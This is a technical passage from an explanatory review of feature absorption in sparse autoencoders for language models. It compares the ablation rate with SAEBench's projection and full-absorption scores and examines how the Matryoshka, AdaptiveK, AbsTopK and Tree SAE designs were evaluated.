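They also trained Top-K SAEs on the Llama model. Absorption appeared in all of these sets, which enforce sparsity differently from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs. Absorption can help a Top-K SAE even without a sparsity penalty, because the SAE uses a fixed number of latents on each token. When absorption makes one latent unnecessary, the SAE can use another to improve the reconstruction of something else. In an experiment on artificial data, a closely related type of SAE set to use two latents per input showed the same pattern.

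These results are good evidence that absorption is widespread. They are less useful for ranking SAE types, because Chanin and colleagues trained only a few of the additional SAEs, and the sets differ in model and L0. They aimed only to show that absorption occurs in each type.

### Later layers and weaker models

The ablation rate stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In the spelling prompt, the word "dog" appears at one position and the model answers at another, after the colon. Early layers gather information about the word at its own position. Attention, which copies information between positions, then moves the first letter to the position where the model answers. After that, changing the activation at "dog" has almost no effect on the answer, whatever the SAE latents there represent.

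Chanin and colleagues used activation patching to find the layer where information about the first letter moves from the word to the final position. They copied an activation from one run of the model into another and measured how much the answer changed. On a sample prompt ending in "creek:", the move happened at around layer 18. The model's layers are numbered 0 to 25, so the ablation measure can't be used on the last eight.

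A rate near zero in those layers would not be evidence for or against absorption. Chanin and colleagues think absorption continues there, since an activation can still contain a letter after the model has copied it elsewhere. If so, someone using the SAE to detect the letter could still miss it because a latent for "short" had absorbed it, but ablation could no longer confirm this. The cut-off presumably varies between models and tasks, so anyone using the measure on a new model would first need to find the layer at which the model moves the information.

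The measure also depends on how well the model does the task. Steps 1 to 5 check that the probe gets a token right, but not that the model does. If the model can't name the first letter, switching off a latent is unlikely to reduce the correct letter's logit by much, so the token stays in the denominator but probably isn't counted as absorbed.

kubadvorak tested how much this matters by making the spelling prompts less effective, using fewer worked examples or corrupted ones. As the model's accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.97, the ablation rate rose from 0.011 to 0.030. That is nearly a threefold difference due to the prompt, not to any change in the SAE. The same post reports a rate of 0.045 for Gemma 2 9B, a larger model in the same family. Part of any such difference between models could reflect how strongly their answers depend on the activation at the word, so it would be risky to conclude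 that the larger model's SAE has more absorption.

This requirement also limits which concepts researchers can study. They need a prompt that reliably makes the model use the concept and answer with a single token. Writing such a prompt is easy for first letters and possible for many facts about words, but hard for concepts like sarcasm or deception.

Ablation is also slow. With up to 200 tokens for each of 26 letters, testing one SAE can involve 5,200 tokens. At an L0 of 59, exact ablation would take about 300,000 runs of the model. Integrated gradients with ten points would reduce this to 52,000, though each run would also need a backward pass. This is manageable for a 2-billion-parameter model, but comparing hundreds of SAEs or using larger models would take much more compute.

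### Absorption that the rate misses

Even where the measure works, it misses two kinds of absorption. One occurs when several latents together supply the missing direction. Suppose two latents fire on the token "shortly", one for "short" and one for a group of similar adverbs, and each supplies half of the S direction. If switching off either one lowers the metric by 3, neither effect exceeds the other by the required 1.0, so the token doesn't count as absorption. But the main latent still fails to fire, as it did on "short", and would mislead a person relying on it just as much.

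The rate also excludes partial absorption. If the main latent fires at even a tenth of its usual strength, the token never enters the list in step 2. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the SAE is used. Checking only whether the main latent fired would still detect the letter, but a threshold on its strength might miss it, and switching off the latent to remove the letter would leave most of the letter information in place.

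For these reasons, Chanin and colleagues think the ablation rate probably understates the true amount of absorption. This seems right on the whole. The main way the rate could overstate absorption is by counting latents that affect the answer through the word's identity, which the second experiment on "short" ruled out only for that word.

The undercount may differ between SAEs, which matters when comparing them. When L0 is high, more latents fire on each token, so more of them could share a letter. The measure would then miss more absorption in SAEs with a high L0, and part of the fall in the rate as L0 rises could come from the rule about a single dominant latent. Zhang and colleagues found a similar trend, which makes it unlikely that ablation itself is the cause but doesn't show how much sharing goes uncounted.

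Chanin and colleagues kept the strict rule because they wanted clear proof that absorption happens in real language models, and a case like "short" is hard to explain any other way. They also sketched a looser version that lets several latents absorb a feature together, lets the main latents fire weakly, and replaces ablation with each latent's contribution along the probe direction.

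## The projection score: how much of the feature other latents carry

Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure of absorption for SAEBench that would work on any SAE at any layer. The ablation rate stops working in late layers, so they replaced ablation with projection, which measures how much each latent adds along the probe's direction at the word itself. The score is the share of the SAE's representation of a letter that comes from latents outside the main set.

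Calculating this share requires the activation, the latents and the probe, but not the model's answer, so the score should depend much less on how well the model does the task. When kubadvorak made the spelling prompts less effective, a projection-based rate stayed at about 0.60 while the ablation rate changed nearly threefold. However, a projection can't show whether the model uses what the latent adds.

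Karvonen and colleagues also found by manual inspection that partial and shared absorption, which the ablation rate misses, were common, and that in some SAEs most cases involved one or both. Chanin describes SAEBench as the de facto standard suite for evaluating SAEs, so how it handles such cases affects many of the absorption figures in the literature.

### Why a latent fires weakly

Chanin and colleagues produced partial absorption when they repeated their experiment on artificial data and varied the parent feature's strength around 1, with a variance of 0.1. The table shows how the trained SAE responded to four inputs.

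| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | absent | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |

The parent's latent fires at full strength when the parent occurs alone. When the parent and child occur together, the parent's latent fires at 0.22 or 0.12, or not at all.

The child's latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio, whatever its activation. When the parent is strong relative to the child, this adds too little of the parent direction, so the parent's latent fires weakly to add the rest.

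The numbers fit this explanation closely. If the child's latent has a decoder direction of length 1 and reconstructs the child exactly, then at an activation of 1.27 it also supplies √(1.27² − 1²) ≈ 0.78 of the parent. The parent's latent supplies the remaining 0.22 when the parent's true strength is 1.00, and the remaining 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the child's latent already supplies slightly too much, so the parent's latent stays off.

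Partial absorption still lowers the L1 penalty. When both features have strength 1, the two latents' activations add up to 1.49, compared with 2.00 if each latent represented only its own feature. Two latents fire in either case, so partial absorption would not lower a penalty on the number of firing latents for this input.

The ablation rate can count only the last row of the table, because it requires the main latent to be inactive. But in the second row, the child's latent supplies about 78% of the parent's direction, which a measure based on projection can record directly.

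### From an appendix to a benchmark

Chanin and colleagues had described such a measure in an appendix, as three changes to the ablation rate. The first replaces ablation with a threshold on a latent's share of the activation's projection. A latent *i* could count as absorbing if

fᵢ (dᵢ · p) / (a · p) > τ_c

where *a* is the activation, *p* is the probe's direction, fᵢ is how strongly the latent fires, dᵢ is its decoder direction and τ_c is the threshold. The second change adds up the shares of several latents before comparing them with the threshold. The third lets the main latents fire, provided that their combined share stays below another threshold, τ_m. Setting τ_m to zero brings back the requirement that they contribute nothing.

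They did not adopt these changes, partly because they saw no principled way to set the extra threshold for several absorbing latents. They think including partial absorption gives a better idea of how much absorption an SAE has overall, while requiring the main latent to be inactive is better for judging whether a latent works as a classifier.

The first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, adopted only the first change and still classified each token as either absorbed or not. As Karvonen and colleagues describe it, a token counted as absorbed if the main latents failed to classify it correctly and one other latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe, supplied at least 40% of the activation's projection.

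The version in the 2025 paper instead gives each token a score between 0 and 1, so there is no need to decide how weakly a main latent must fire before a token counts as absorbed. If a main latent supplies most of the first-letter feature, the score is low.

### Three conditions and a formula

SAEBench trains the probes and chooses the main latents as described earlier, with the same 0.03 rule, but tries at most 10 latents per letter where Chanin and colleagues tried 15. It then checks three conditions on each test token that starts with the letter:

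1. The probe classifies the token's first letter correctly.
2. The main latents contribute less along the probe's direction than the activation contains:

   M < a · p, where M = Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · p) over the main latents

3. The absorbing latents contribute at least a minimum share of the activation's projection:

   A / (a · p) ≥ τ_pa, where A = Σ fᵢ (dᵢ · p) over the absorbing latents

If all three hold, the token's score is

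projection score = A / (A + M)

Here *a* is the model's activation at the token, and *p* is the probe's direction. For each latent *i*, fᵢ is its activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction. Both *p* and dᵢ are scaled to length 1. M and A are the total contributions of the main and absorbing latents, and τ_pa is the minimum share.

To count as absorbing, a latent must be outside the main set, contribute a positive amount and have a cosine similarity of at least τ_ps with the probe. If more than A_max latents qualify, only the A_max with the largest contributions count.

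A token that fails condition 2 or 3 scores 0. The SAE's overall score is the mean over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly, including those that score 0.

Condition 3 divides by the activation's projection, but the score divides by the amount the latents supply. The score leaves out any of the probe's direction that is in the decoder's constant offset or the reconstruction error, so it doesn't penalize an SAE that loses half of the letter in its reconstruction. If the latents outside the main set contribute nothing, the score is 0, the best possible value, even if the main latents miss the letter completely. Detecting that failure requires a separate measure of recall or reconstruction.

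### Two tokens

Suppose that the activation for "salmon" has a projection of 10 on the S probe. The main S latent contributes 2 and a latent for the word "salmon" contributes 6. The main latent falls short of 10, so the token meets condition 2, and

projection score = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75

The latents contribute 8 of the 10 units, and the other 2 come from the offset and the error. This is a clear case of partial absorption if the S latent normally contributes much more than 2 units. The ablation rate would exclude this case because the S latent fires.

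Now suppose that the activation for "sudden" has a projection of 10.5. The main S latent contributes 8, and five other latents contribute 0.4 each, for a total of 2:

projection score = 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.20

No other latent has replaced the S latent here. The S latent supplies about 76% of the activation's projection, and each of the others supplies about 4%. The other latents might respond to the word's meaning, its part of speech or the style of the prompt, and align slightly with the S probe for reasons unrelated to spelling.

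The S latent might even be firing at its usual strength. If it contributes 8 on most S words, then "sudden" differs only in having an activation that lies a little further along the probe. The formula can't detect this because it doesn't compare the latent's contribution with its contribution on other tokens. It counts the activation's whole projection as the amount the main latents should supply.

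If these were the only two tokens, the SAE's score would be 0.475. About a fifth of that would come from "sudden", where the evidence for absorption is weak.

### What the published defaults let in

The formula has three settings that could exclude tokens like "sudden". Karvonen and colleagues give a default for each:

| Setting | Published default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of the projection, τ_pa | 0 | Any positive contribution is enough |
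| Minimum cosine similarity with the probe, τ_ps | −1 | No latent is too poorly aligned |
| Maximum number of absorbing latents, A_max | Number of latents in the SAE | No limit |

These values effectively disable the settings, so every latent outside the main set that makes any positive contribution along the probe counts as absorbing.

The score ignores negative contributions, so they can't cancel the positive ones. Suppose five more latents fire on "sudden" and contribute −0.4 each. The contributions from latents outside the main set now sum to zero, and the activation's projection falls to 8.5. The main latent's contribution of 8 is still below 8.5, so the score is still 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.20.

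Many small contributions can raise the score even without absorption. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, half of all random directions have a positive cosine similarity with the probe, averaging about 0.017. Suppose 59 latents fire equally strongly, one of them a main latent with a cosine of 0.52 and the rest pointing in random directions. About 29 of the others would contribute positively, adding up to 29 × 0.017 ≈ 0.49 times one latent's activation, compared with 0.52 times for the main latent. The score would then be about 0.49. If we ignore the offset and the error, condition 2 would hold on roughly half of such tokens, so the average score would be about 0.24.

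Real latents don't point in random directions or fire equally strongly, so this is only a rough guide. Karvonen and colleagues found that measured absorption falls as L0 rises. If chance contributions dominated the published scores, absorption should appear to rise instead, because more latents fire on each token at higher L0. Chance therefore can't explain their main trend, though it could still raise the scores of individual SAEs.

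Condition 2 causes another problem because it is a hard cutoff. If the main latent's contribution on "sudden" rose from 8 to 10.4 and the other latents stayed the same, the score would fall only from 0.20 to 0.16, but at 10.5 it would drop to 0. Two SAEs that treat a token almost identically can therefore receive different scores.

The raw projection may also include a constant unrelated to the letter, because activations usually share a common average that can have a component along the probe. The probe's offset corrects for this constant when classifying tokens, but the published formula does not. If the constant is +2, the main latents will appear to fall short by 2 even when they detect the letter perfectly. A constant of −5 could hide real absorption. If the letter accounts for 10 units and the main latents supply 6, the total projection is 5, so condition 2 fails and the token scores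 0.

### Stricter settings in later descriptions

Later papers describe the benchmark's rule differently. According to *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, at most three latents can count as absorbing, each needs a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe, and together they must supply at least 40% of the activation's projection. *AdaptiveK* (Yao, Zhang and Du, 2025), a paper on SAEs that use more latents for more complex text, also includes only the top few absorbing latents.

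With these settings, "salmon" keeps its score of 0.75 if its latent has a cosine of at least 0.1, because that latent supplies 60% of the projection. "Sudden" drops to 0 because any three of its five small contributors together supply only 1.2 of 10.5, or about 11%. The mean falls from 0.475 to 0.375 even though the SAE hasn't changed.

The stricter cosine threshold of 0.1 would remove nearly all chance alignments, since it is almost five standard deviations from zero for random directions. But it would probably also remove some real absorption, since the typical cosines Chanin and colleagues found for absorbing latents started at about 0.05.

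Readers therefore can't tell from a citation of SAEBench alone which rule produced a score. SAE Bench's software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, offers a separate branch, stable_paper_version, for reproducing the paper's results. A paper that reports the score should give the version and the three settings, because otherwise a difference in score between a new SAE and a published one could come from the software.

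### The full-absorption score

The software also reports a stricter score that counts only full absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* gives the exact criteria for a token:

- Every main latent has an activation below 10⁻⁸, which is zero for practical purposes.
- Among the other latents, the one with the largest contribution supplies at least 40% of the activation's projection.
- This latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe.

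The full-absorption score for a letter is the share of its tokens that meet these criteria. Yao and colleagues report it next to the mean of the fractional scores, which they call the mean absorption fraction.

Neither "salmon" nor "sudden" counts, because the S latent fires on both. In the artificial data, only the input with a parent strength of 0.75 would count, although the child's latent also supplies most of the parent's direction on the other two inputs with both features.

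The full-absorption score is more similar to the ablation rate than the fractional score is. The full-absorption score and the ablation rate both require the main latents to be inactive, and both use the same cosine threshold. However, the ablation rate requires one latent's effect on the answer to exceed the next largest by 1.0, while the full-absorption score requires a minimum share of 40% instead.

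The full-absorption score and the ablation rate can still disagree. Suppose the main latents do not fire on "shortly" and two other latents each supply 45% of the projection onto the S direction. The token counts as full absorption because the largest contribution exceeds 40%, but the ablation rate would probably reject it because neither latent dominates. Conversely, a latent that supplies only 30% of the projection might have by far the largest effect on the answer. The ablation rate could count that token, but the full-absorption score could not.

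Reporting both SAEBench scores makes each easier to interpret. If the fractional score is high and the full-absorption score is near zero, the main latents usually still fire, or no single latent replaces them. The cause could be partial absorption, several latents sharing the feature, or many small contributions adding up, like those on "sudden". A high full-absorption score is stronger evidence that the main latents fail to fire on some tokens where the feature is present and that particular latents replace them there.

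### What an average of 0.30 means

A mean projection score of 0.30 can arise in very different ways. Other latents might carry all of the letter feature on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest, in which case the letter's main latents miss that 30%. Or other latents might carry 30% of the feature on every token. The main latents then still fire on every token, which is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the letter is present.

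*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the SAEBench score as the fraction of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. In its example, a latent misses three tokens, others compensate fully, and the score is 30%. The formula would give 30% only if the other latents contributed nothing on the tokens that the main latent detects. The full-absorption score fits this description better because it counts cases.

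The same explanation suggests that the score would flag a serious failure if no other latent covered the missing tokens. But under the published formula, those tokens would add nothing to the score. The SAE would seem to have less absorption than one in which other latents covered them, even though it had lost more information.

Karvonen and colleagues plot 1 minus the score so that higher values are better, as on their other measures. An SAE plotted at 0.95 therefore has a projection score of 0.05, and one plotted at 0.90 has a score of 0.10. The two points look close together, but the second SAE has twice as much measured absorption. Yao and colleagues keep the original direction, in which lower is better, so it is worth checking the axis before comparing figures from different papers.

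### Running time

Karvonen and colleagues timed the absorption test on SAEs with 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, using one Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Set-up took 33 minutes, and each SAE then took 26 minutes. Set-up includes storing the model's activations and training the probes, and researchers can reuse the results for every SAE trained on the same layer. Testing six SAEs with different L0 values on one layer would therefore take 33 + 6 × 26 = 189 minutes, or a little over three hours.

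At 26 minutes per SAE, the absorption test is one of the slower tests in the suite. Only RAVEL, which checks whether editing latents can change one fact about a city or person without changing others, took longer, at 45 minutes. Projections are quick to compute, so much of the time presumably goes into k-sparse probing, which trains a series of classifiers for each of the 26 letters. Wider SAEs and larger models would change these times.

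## Reading and comparing benchmark scores

A projection score means little by itself because it also depends on the SAE's L0, width and training data and on the language model, often more than on the SAE's design. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs under common conditions, which helps separate these effects.

### Absorption among the eight metrics

SAEBench's eight metrics fall into four groups. Absorption and sparse probing make up the concept detection group. Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can sort texts by topic, profession or sentiment. The second group contains only automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts which texts will activate it. The third contains only loss recovered, which measures how well the original model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The other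 four metrics, including RAVEL, test whether someone can change or remove one concept without disturbing others.

Karvonen and colleagues describe absorption as a diagnostic metric, since finding a word's first letter doesn't require an SAE. They also advise against combining the eight metrics into one number, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

The suite covers seven designs at three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target L0 values from 20 to 640. Karvonen and colleagues trained these SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data can't explain differences in score.

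### Sparsity, width and reconstruction

Absorption falls as L0 rises, as it did with the ablation rate. But automated interpretability often gets worse as L0 rises, and sparse probing sometimes does best at moderate values, so Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. Because of the trend in absorption, comparisons at different L0s can easily mislead. A new design tested at an L0 of 200 would probably show less absorption than a baseline at 50, even if the design made no difference.

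Absorption got worse for every design as width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for Matryoshka. The Gemma Scope SAEs showed the same trend between 16,000 and 1 million latents, on both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved with width, so choosing an SAE by those two metrics would tend to favor one with more absorption.

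Reconstruction is also a poor guide to absorption when comparing designs. At an L0 below 100, the designs rank as follows on loss recovered, from best to worst: BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. Matryoshka comes fifth but has the least absorption in the usual range of L0. P-anneal, which gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training, reconstructs worse than Gated but consistently absorbs less. ReLU has both the worst reconstruction and the most absorption.

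Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs such as Matryoshka lead by 30–40% on absorption and on one of the disentanglement metrics. Their plots show 1 minus the absorption score, so the size of the improvement depends on whether the percentage refers to the plotted value or to the score itself. Suppose a baseline has a projection score of 0.35, plotted as 0.65. Raising the plotted value by 35% gives 0.88, which is a projection score of 0.12, about a third of the baseline's. Cutting the projection score itself by 35% gives 0.23.

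### How ReLU went from low absorption to the highest

Training details can greatly affect absorption scores, as the ReLU result shows. In the first release of SAEBench, in December 2024, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than other designs. Karvonen and colleagues retrained them with an improved method for the next release, and the retrained SAEs had the most absorption. After inspecting the original SAEs, the researchers concluded that the low scores had probably come from a high percentage of dead latents, which never fire.

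This explanation is plausible because a dead latent can't absorb anything. If most of the latents that might have represented single words are dead, the SAE behaves like a narrower one, and narrower SAEs absorb less. The switch to fractional scores between the releases may also explain part of the reversal. SAEBench's online browser still lists both sets of results, under "Dec 24" and "Jan 25", and a comparison that mixes them would be unreliable.

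A low absorption score is a good sign only if most of the latents are alive, because an SAE could also score low by failing to learn specific concepts, which would make it less useful.

### Why a Matryoshka SAE should absorb less

Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2024, naming them after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and training asks several nested groups of them to reconstruct the activation. One group might be the first 1,536 latents, the next the first 4,608, and so on up to the full set. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write the loss as a sum over the group sizes *m*:

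loss = Σ (‖a − âₘ‖² + λSₘ)

âₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty and λ is its weight. The loss also includes a term that discourages dead latents, and versions based on Top-K have no sparsity penalty. The smallest group has to reconstruct the activation without the later latents, so it tends to learn general concepts that apply to many inputs. If the "starts with S" latent is in this group and the "short" latent comes later, the smallest group's reconstruction gets worse when the S latent doesn't fire on "short".

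The size of this effect is easy to calculate for the earlier example, where the parent feature is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. Suppose the inner group contains only the parent's latent and the outer group contains both the parent's and the child's latents. For simplicity, let the penalty be the number of latents that fire.

| | Interpretable solution | Absorbed solution |
|---|---|---|
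| Mean squared error, inner group | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared error, outer group | 0 | 0 |
| Latents firing, inner group | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Latents firing, outer group | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption now lowers the sparsity penalty by 0.10λ but adds 0.05 to the squared error, so it lowers the loss only if λ is above 0.5. In an ordinary SAE, which has only the outer group, absorption lowers the loss for any positive λ.

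This protection is lost if the "short" latent is also in the inner group, because both latents are then available to every group and the usual incentive for absorption returns. Very common words may well have latents that early in the order, which could be one reason Matryoshka SAEs still show some absorption.

### Feature hedging

Even in the interpretable solution, the inner group in this example has a squared error of 0.05, because it has no latent for the child. Mixing some of the child's direction into the parent's latent can reduce this error.

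With one latent and no sparsity penalty or offset, the best direction is the parent's plus about 0.24 times the child's. Adding the child's direction makes the reconstruction slightly worse when the parent occurs alone but better when both occur, and it lowers the mean squared error from 0.050 to 0.038. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing feature hedging. When they trained a single-latent SAE on features with these frequencies, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's, close to the calculated value. Raising the L1 penalty didn't help, because the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would.

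Unlike absorption, which comes from the pressure for sparsity, hedging comes from the pressure to reconstruct well with too few latents, so it gets worse as an SAE gets narrower. It doesn't need a strict hierarchy, since it can also mix features that merely tend to occur together or tend not to. The inner groups of a Matryoshka SAE are effectively narrow SAEs, so Chanin and colleagues argue that the design reduces absorption but increases hedging.

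One way to measure hedging in language model SAEs is to add 64 latents to a trained SAE, continue training, and check how far the old decoder directions move along the new ones. If an old latent had been hedging, part of its direction should move into the new latent that now represents the missing feature. Movement along random directions is subtracted, and the result is compared with an SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs, though even SAEs with 65,536 latents showed some hedging.

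The absorption score would probably miss this problem. A hedged S latent still fires on "short" and still supplies the S direction, so the token gets a good score. But the latent also adds a little of the "short" direction to "snake", which would matter to someone using the latent to edit the model's behaviour.

It's less clear how much hedging hurts Matryoshka SAEs in practice. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, they lead on several metrics that test whether researchers can change one concept without affecting others, at least at the usual L0 values. We'd expect them to do badly on these metrics if hedging were severe, so the results suggest that reducing absorption is worth the added hedging for the concepts SAEBench covers. The advantage may shrink or disappear in narrower SAEs, and it often disappears at an L0 above 200. Chanin and colleagues found that changing the weight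 of each group's loss can balance absorption and hedging better, though it eliminates neither.

### Three later designs

Several papers have since used absorption scores to support a new design. Yao and colleagues tested AdaptiveK, which uses more latents on texts it predicts to be complex. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) lets latents take negative values, so a single latent can represent "man" when positive and "woman" when negative. *Tree SAE* assigns latents to parents and lets a child fire only when its parent does. The table shows how well each paper matched its baselines.

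| | AdaptiveK | AbsTopK | Tree SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B | Four models | GPT-2 small |
| Width | 16,384 | 16 times the activation's dimension | 24,576 |
| L0 | 214 on average | One value per model, 51 to 256 | 32, 48, 64 and 80 |
| Main baselines | Published SAEBench SAEs | TopK and JumpReLU | TopK and Matryoshka |
| Training data, new design | 250,000 tokens | About 123 million tokens | 500 million tokens |
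| Training data, baselines | 500 million tokens | About 123 million tokens | 500 million tokens |

#### AdaptiveK

Yao and colleagues report less absorption than in the published SAEs on both the fractional and the full-absorption score. They consider this especially impressive because the published SAEs had 2,000 times more training data (about 244,000 training steps, compared with about 122).

However, less training could reduce absorption. A word that makes up one token in 50,000 would appear about 5 times in AdaptiveK's training data and 10,000 times in SAEBench's. An SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for a word that appears only five times, and without that latent, nothing can absorb the word's first letter. Short training could also increase measured absorption by leaving the letter latents weak, so we can't tell which design the mismatch favours.

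The obvious test is to train a TopK SAE on the same 250,000 tokens as AdaptiveK. Yao and colleagues trained baselines on equal data for the four other SAEBench metrics they report, but not for absorption. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated TopK and ReLU SAEs partway through training, starting at 5 million tokens. The earliest versions still had 20 times as much data as AdaptiveK, but they would be a much closer match in training data than the finished SAEs.

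Matching L0 is harder when a sparse autoencoder varies it between inputs. AdaptiveK used between 96 and 291 latents on the test texts, with an average of 214. It may use quite different numbers on the short spelling prompts in the absorption test, so a fair comparison would match the average L0 on those prompts.

#### AbsTopK

Zhu and colleagues trained their own baselines and published the scores as numbers. They reported 1 minus the absorption score, which the table converts back, so lower values in the table mean less absorption. The column *k* gives the number of latents the TopK and AbsTopK SAEs use per token.

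| Model and layer | k | AbsTopK | TopK | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 3 | 51 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 51 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 6 | 76 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 76 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 230 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 14 | 230 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 256 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
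| Qwen3-4B, layer 20 | 256 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

AbsTopK has less absorption than TopK in six of the eight rows, ties in one, and has more on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that SAEBench uses. The average advantage is about 0.02. If the two designs were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight. The scores have no error bars, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily come from the random starting point of training.

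Zhu and colleagues used the same *k* for TopK and AbsTopK. For JumpReLU they say only that they followed the configuration of earlier work, so its L0 may differ. They also tested absorption at only one value of *k* per model, about a tenth of the activation's dimension. For Gemma 2 2B, *k* was 230, above the 20 to 200 that most people use, so the results may not hold for a typical SAE.

Negative activations may also lead the test to understate absorption in AbsTopK SAEs. Zhu and colleagues describe using the thresholds from SAEBench's first release, which require an absorbing latent to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe. A latent whose decoder direction has a cosine of −0.1 with the S probe and whose activation is −5 adds 0.5 along the probe, as much as a latent with a cosine of 0.1 and an activation of 5. The cosine rule would count the second latent as absorbing but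 ignore the first. A fairer rule would check the sign of the contribution instead of the sign of the cosine.

#### Tree SAE

The comparison in *Tree SAE* is the best matched of the three. All the SAEs had the same training data and optimiser settings, and the Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka's L0 at each level. For example, at a total L0 of 32, a two-level Matryoshka SAE used 26.11 latents from its first level and 5.89 from its second, while the Tree SAE used 26 and 6.

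Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had about the same amount of absorption, and both had less than TopK. A fourth design, Matching Pursuit, had more absorption than TopK even though it had the best reconstruction.

The tree's rule prevents one form of absorption, because a parent's latent can't be inactive while its assigned child fires. The rule doesn't prevent partial absorption or absorption by a latent elsewhere in the tree, and training may not have placed the latent for "short" under the one for S. This may be why the explicit tree does no better than Matryoshka in the main comparison.

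The Tree SAEs also had more dead latents than the other designs, which may account for some of their low absorption. Given the ReLU reversal, this possibility is a reason to read their scores carefully.

In another experiment, which varied the width, the Tree SAE beat Matryoshka at about 6,000 latents and roughly equalled it at larger widths. L0 also rose with width, from 8 at the smallest to 64 at the largest. The two designs can still be compared at each width, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width on absorption, because the higher L0 would tend to offset the harm from greater width.

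### Why Pythia-160M gives a different picture

Karvonen and colleagues found similar reconstruction trends on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, but the patterns differed substantially on metrics that use labelled concepts, including absorption. They attributed this to weaker representations of these concepts in Pythia, the smaller model, and therefore based their main conclusions on Gemma.

The formula suggests that a weak representation of the first letter could inflate the score. If the activation contains only a small amount of the letter's direction, the main latents contribute little along the probe. Small accidental contributions from other latents then make up a larger share of the total and raise the score, regardless of the SAE's design. The benchmark excludes tokens that the probe gets wrong, but a probe can get a token right even when the model represents its first letter weakly.

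Chance alignments are also larger in small models. Activations in Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions, a third as many as in Gemma 2 2B, so roughly a quarter of random directions would pass the 0.025 threshold, compared with a ninth in Gemma.

The AbsTopK results fit this account, since scores for Pythia-70M are about twice those for Qwen3-4B. But the Pythia SAEs also have a much lower *k*, which should raise absorption, and far fewer latents, which should reduce it, so we can't isolate the effect of the model from this table.

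A higher score on Pythia is not evidence that its SAEs absorb more, and the best design on a small model may not be the best on a large one. *Tree SAE* ranks designs on GPT-2 small, which has the same activation dimension as Pythia-160M, so its ranking also needs confirmation on a larger model. Matryoshka beat TopK on GPT-2 small, as it did on Gemma, which is somewhat reassuring.

### What a fair report contains

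A fair comparison of designs covers a range of L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training several SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves. This is also more practical than matching single points, because designs that use a sparsity penalty rarely hit a target L0 exactly. If a new design has less absorption only because its L0 is higher, its points will lie on the baseline's curve.

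Baselines for a new SAE should use the same language model, layer, width and training data, and the results should include the fraction of dead latents in each SAE. Published SAEs are suitable baselines only if the new SAE follows the same training recipe. All scores should also come from the same version of the benchmark, with the same thresholds.

Several training runs with different random seeds would show whether a small difference is real. This needn't take long for small models. Each SAE with 24,576 latents in *Tree SAE* took less than 3 hours to train on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, five seeds for two designs at four L0 values would take at most 120 hours on the same card. A gap of 0.02 between the designs would be convincing if it appeared at every seed, but much less so if each design's scores varied by 0.05 between seeds.

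The report should include both the fractional score and the full-absorption score. For example, a rule that forces the parent's latent to fire could turn full absorption into partial absorption. The full score would then fall to zero even if other latents still supplied most of the letter's direction.

Results by letter show whether an improvement is general. An average can fall because one or two letters improved a lot, and an average over tokens gives more weight to letters that begin many words. Yao and colleagues plot both scores for each letter, so this is easy to check for AdaptiveK. With the same plots for the baselines, a reader could compare the designs letter by letter, which is more sensitive than comparing two averages because it removes the large differences between easy and hard letters. If the scores vary between letters with a standard deviation of 0.15, the average over 26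 letters has a standard error of about 0.03, which is as large as most of the gaps between AbsTopK and TopK.

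## Checking that a score means absorption

Matching L0, width and training data makes a comparison between SAEs fairer, but it doesn't show that either score comes from absorption. A projection score can be high even when no specific latent has taken over from the parent's latent.

### Four other causes of a high score

| Cause | Why the projection score rises | Control |
|---|---|---|
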